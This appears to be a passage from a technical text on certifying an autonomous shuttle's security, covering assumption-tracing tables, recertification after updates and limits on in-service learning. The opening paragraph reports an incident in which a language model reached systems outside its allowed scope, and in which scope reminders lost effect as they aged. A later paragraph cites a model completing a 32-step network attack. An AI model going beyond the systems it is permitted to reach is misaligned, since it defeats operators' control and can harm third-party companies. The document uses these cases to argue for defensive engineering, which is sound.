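Nobody intended to harm the companies involved, which supports leaving the attacker's goal out of the shuttle's clauses. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder about which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it was three turns old. The shuttle's manufacturer should therefore physically disconnect its test network from working shuttles and the internet, rather than rely on telling the model where it may go.

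### Linking clauses, assumptions and tests

A clause can go out of date even if the shuttle doesn't change, because researchers may publish a new attack or equipment may become cheap. Breier and Hou cite prices of tens of dollars for equipment that disturbs a chip through its power supply, and a few hundred dollars for equipment that uses electromagnetic pulses. If analysts reclassify a device from specialised to standard, an attack that scored 16 points drops to 12, and its feasibility rating rises from medium to high.

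The engineers can keep track of such changes by linking each assumption to the clauses that rely on it and the tests that support it. Part of the shuttle's list might look like this:

| Assumption | Clauses that rely on it | Tests to repeat | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single attack falsifies two position sources | Position | Trials that record all three sources | A new sensor or new positioning software |
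| The lidar measures distances correctly | Perception, position | Obstacle and lane trials | A new lidar, or a new attack on lidars |
| The attacker's equipment is on the list | Position, perception | 300 trials with the new device | A new device, or a fall in the price of one left off the list |
| Nobody can forge an approved signature | Messages, software | Replacement of the algorithms | A published weakness |
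| The language model can send only the permitted messages | Instructions | Trials with the program that replaces the model | A new type of message |

If the manufacturer buys a different lidar, the first two rows show which two clauses and trials the engineers need to review. A new language model doesn't require them to review the last row, so they have to repeat only the instruction trials that use the real model.

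Pasquale and colleagues use links of this kind in their smart home to trace a problem to its cause. If unknown devices keep joining the home's network, the system can block each one, but this doesn't fix the cause. The links lead back to an assumption that an eight-character password is long enough, and revising that assumption results in a stronger password. An engineer still has to choose the new length, since a tenant may not know what is sufficient.

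The list can flag only the links that somebody has recorded. If nobody had noticed that the lidar search depended on the satellite position, the list would not have flagged the lidar trials when the satellite receiver changed. The team that writes rebuttals should therefore check the links too, by treating each assumption as false and seeing which clauses fail.

### Recertifying systems that change

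Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that autonomous systems are long-lived and keep changing while they run, in ways designers can hardly foresee. Evidence from a trial applies only to the version tested. A small change can matter. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second network that no earlier model had solved. A certificate for the shuttle should therefore identify the exact version of each program and learned model.

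Repeating every test after every update isn't practical. The position clause requires 300 trials for each of five kinds of equipment (transmitters, lasers, lamps, mirrors and materials that stick to the shuttle). That makes 1,500 trials, which take 30 days at 50 a day. The software clause gives the manufacturer 14 days to repair a serious flaw. If the manufacturer followed both clauses exactly, the operator would have to withdraw the shuttle whenever a repair affected the positioning software.

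Running fewer trials after each update gives the manufacturer too little evidence about each version. Thirty trials without a successful attack show only that the attack success rate is below about 10%, and the manufacturer can't combine trials from ten different versions as though they all tested the same one.

The links allow a more selective approach. An update to the passenger display needs no track trials if the manufacturer can show that the display is still separate from the brakes. A change to the positioning software needs the full series of trials, but the shuttle could return to service at a lower speed before they are complete, once the testers have replayed all known attacks in simulation. At 15 km/h the shuttle stops in about 2.9 m, a quarter of the distance it needs at 30 km/h. This is worse than completing the trials first, but probably better than leaving a known flaw unrepaired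 for a month.

Learning during service is harder to justify. If the shuttle adjusted its perception model every day, the trial results would come from a model no longer in use, and an attacker could influence what the model learned by placing objects along the route. The engineers can prohibit any program that affects steering or braking from learning in service. The shuttle can still record difficult scenes for the manufacturer to use in training a new version, which goes through the same tests as any other update. The shuttle will adapt more slowly to a new kind of road sign, but the operator will know which version is running and what evidence supports it.
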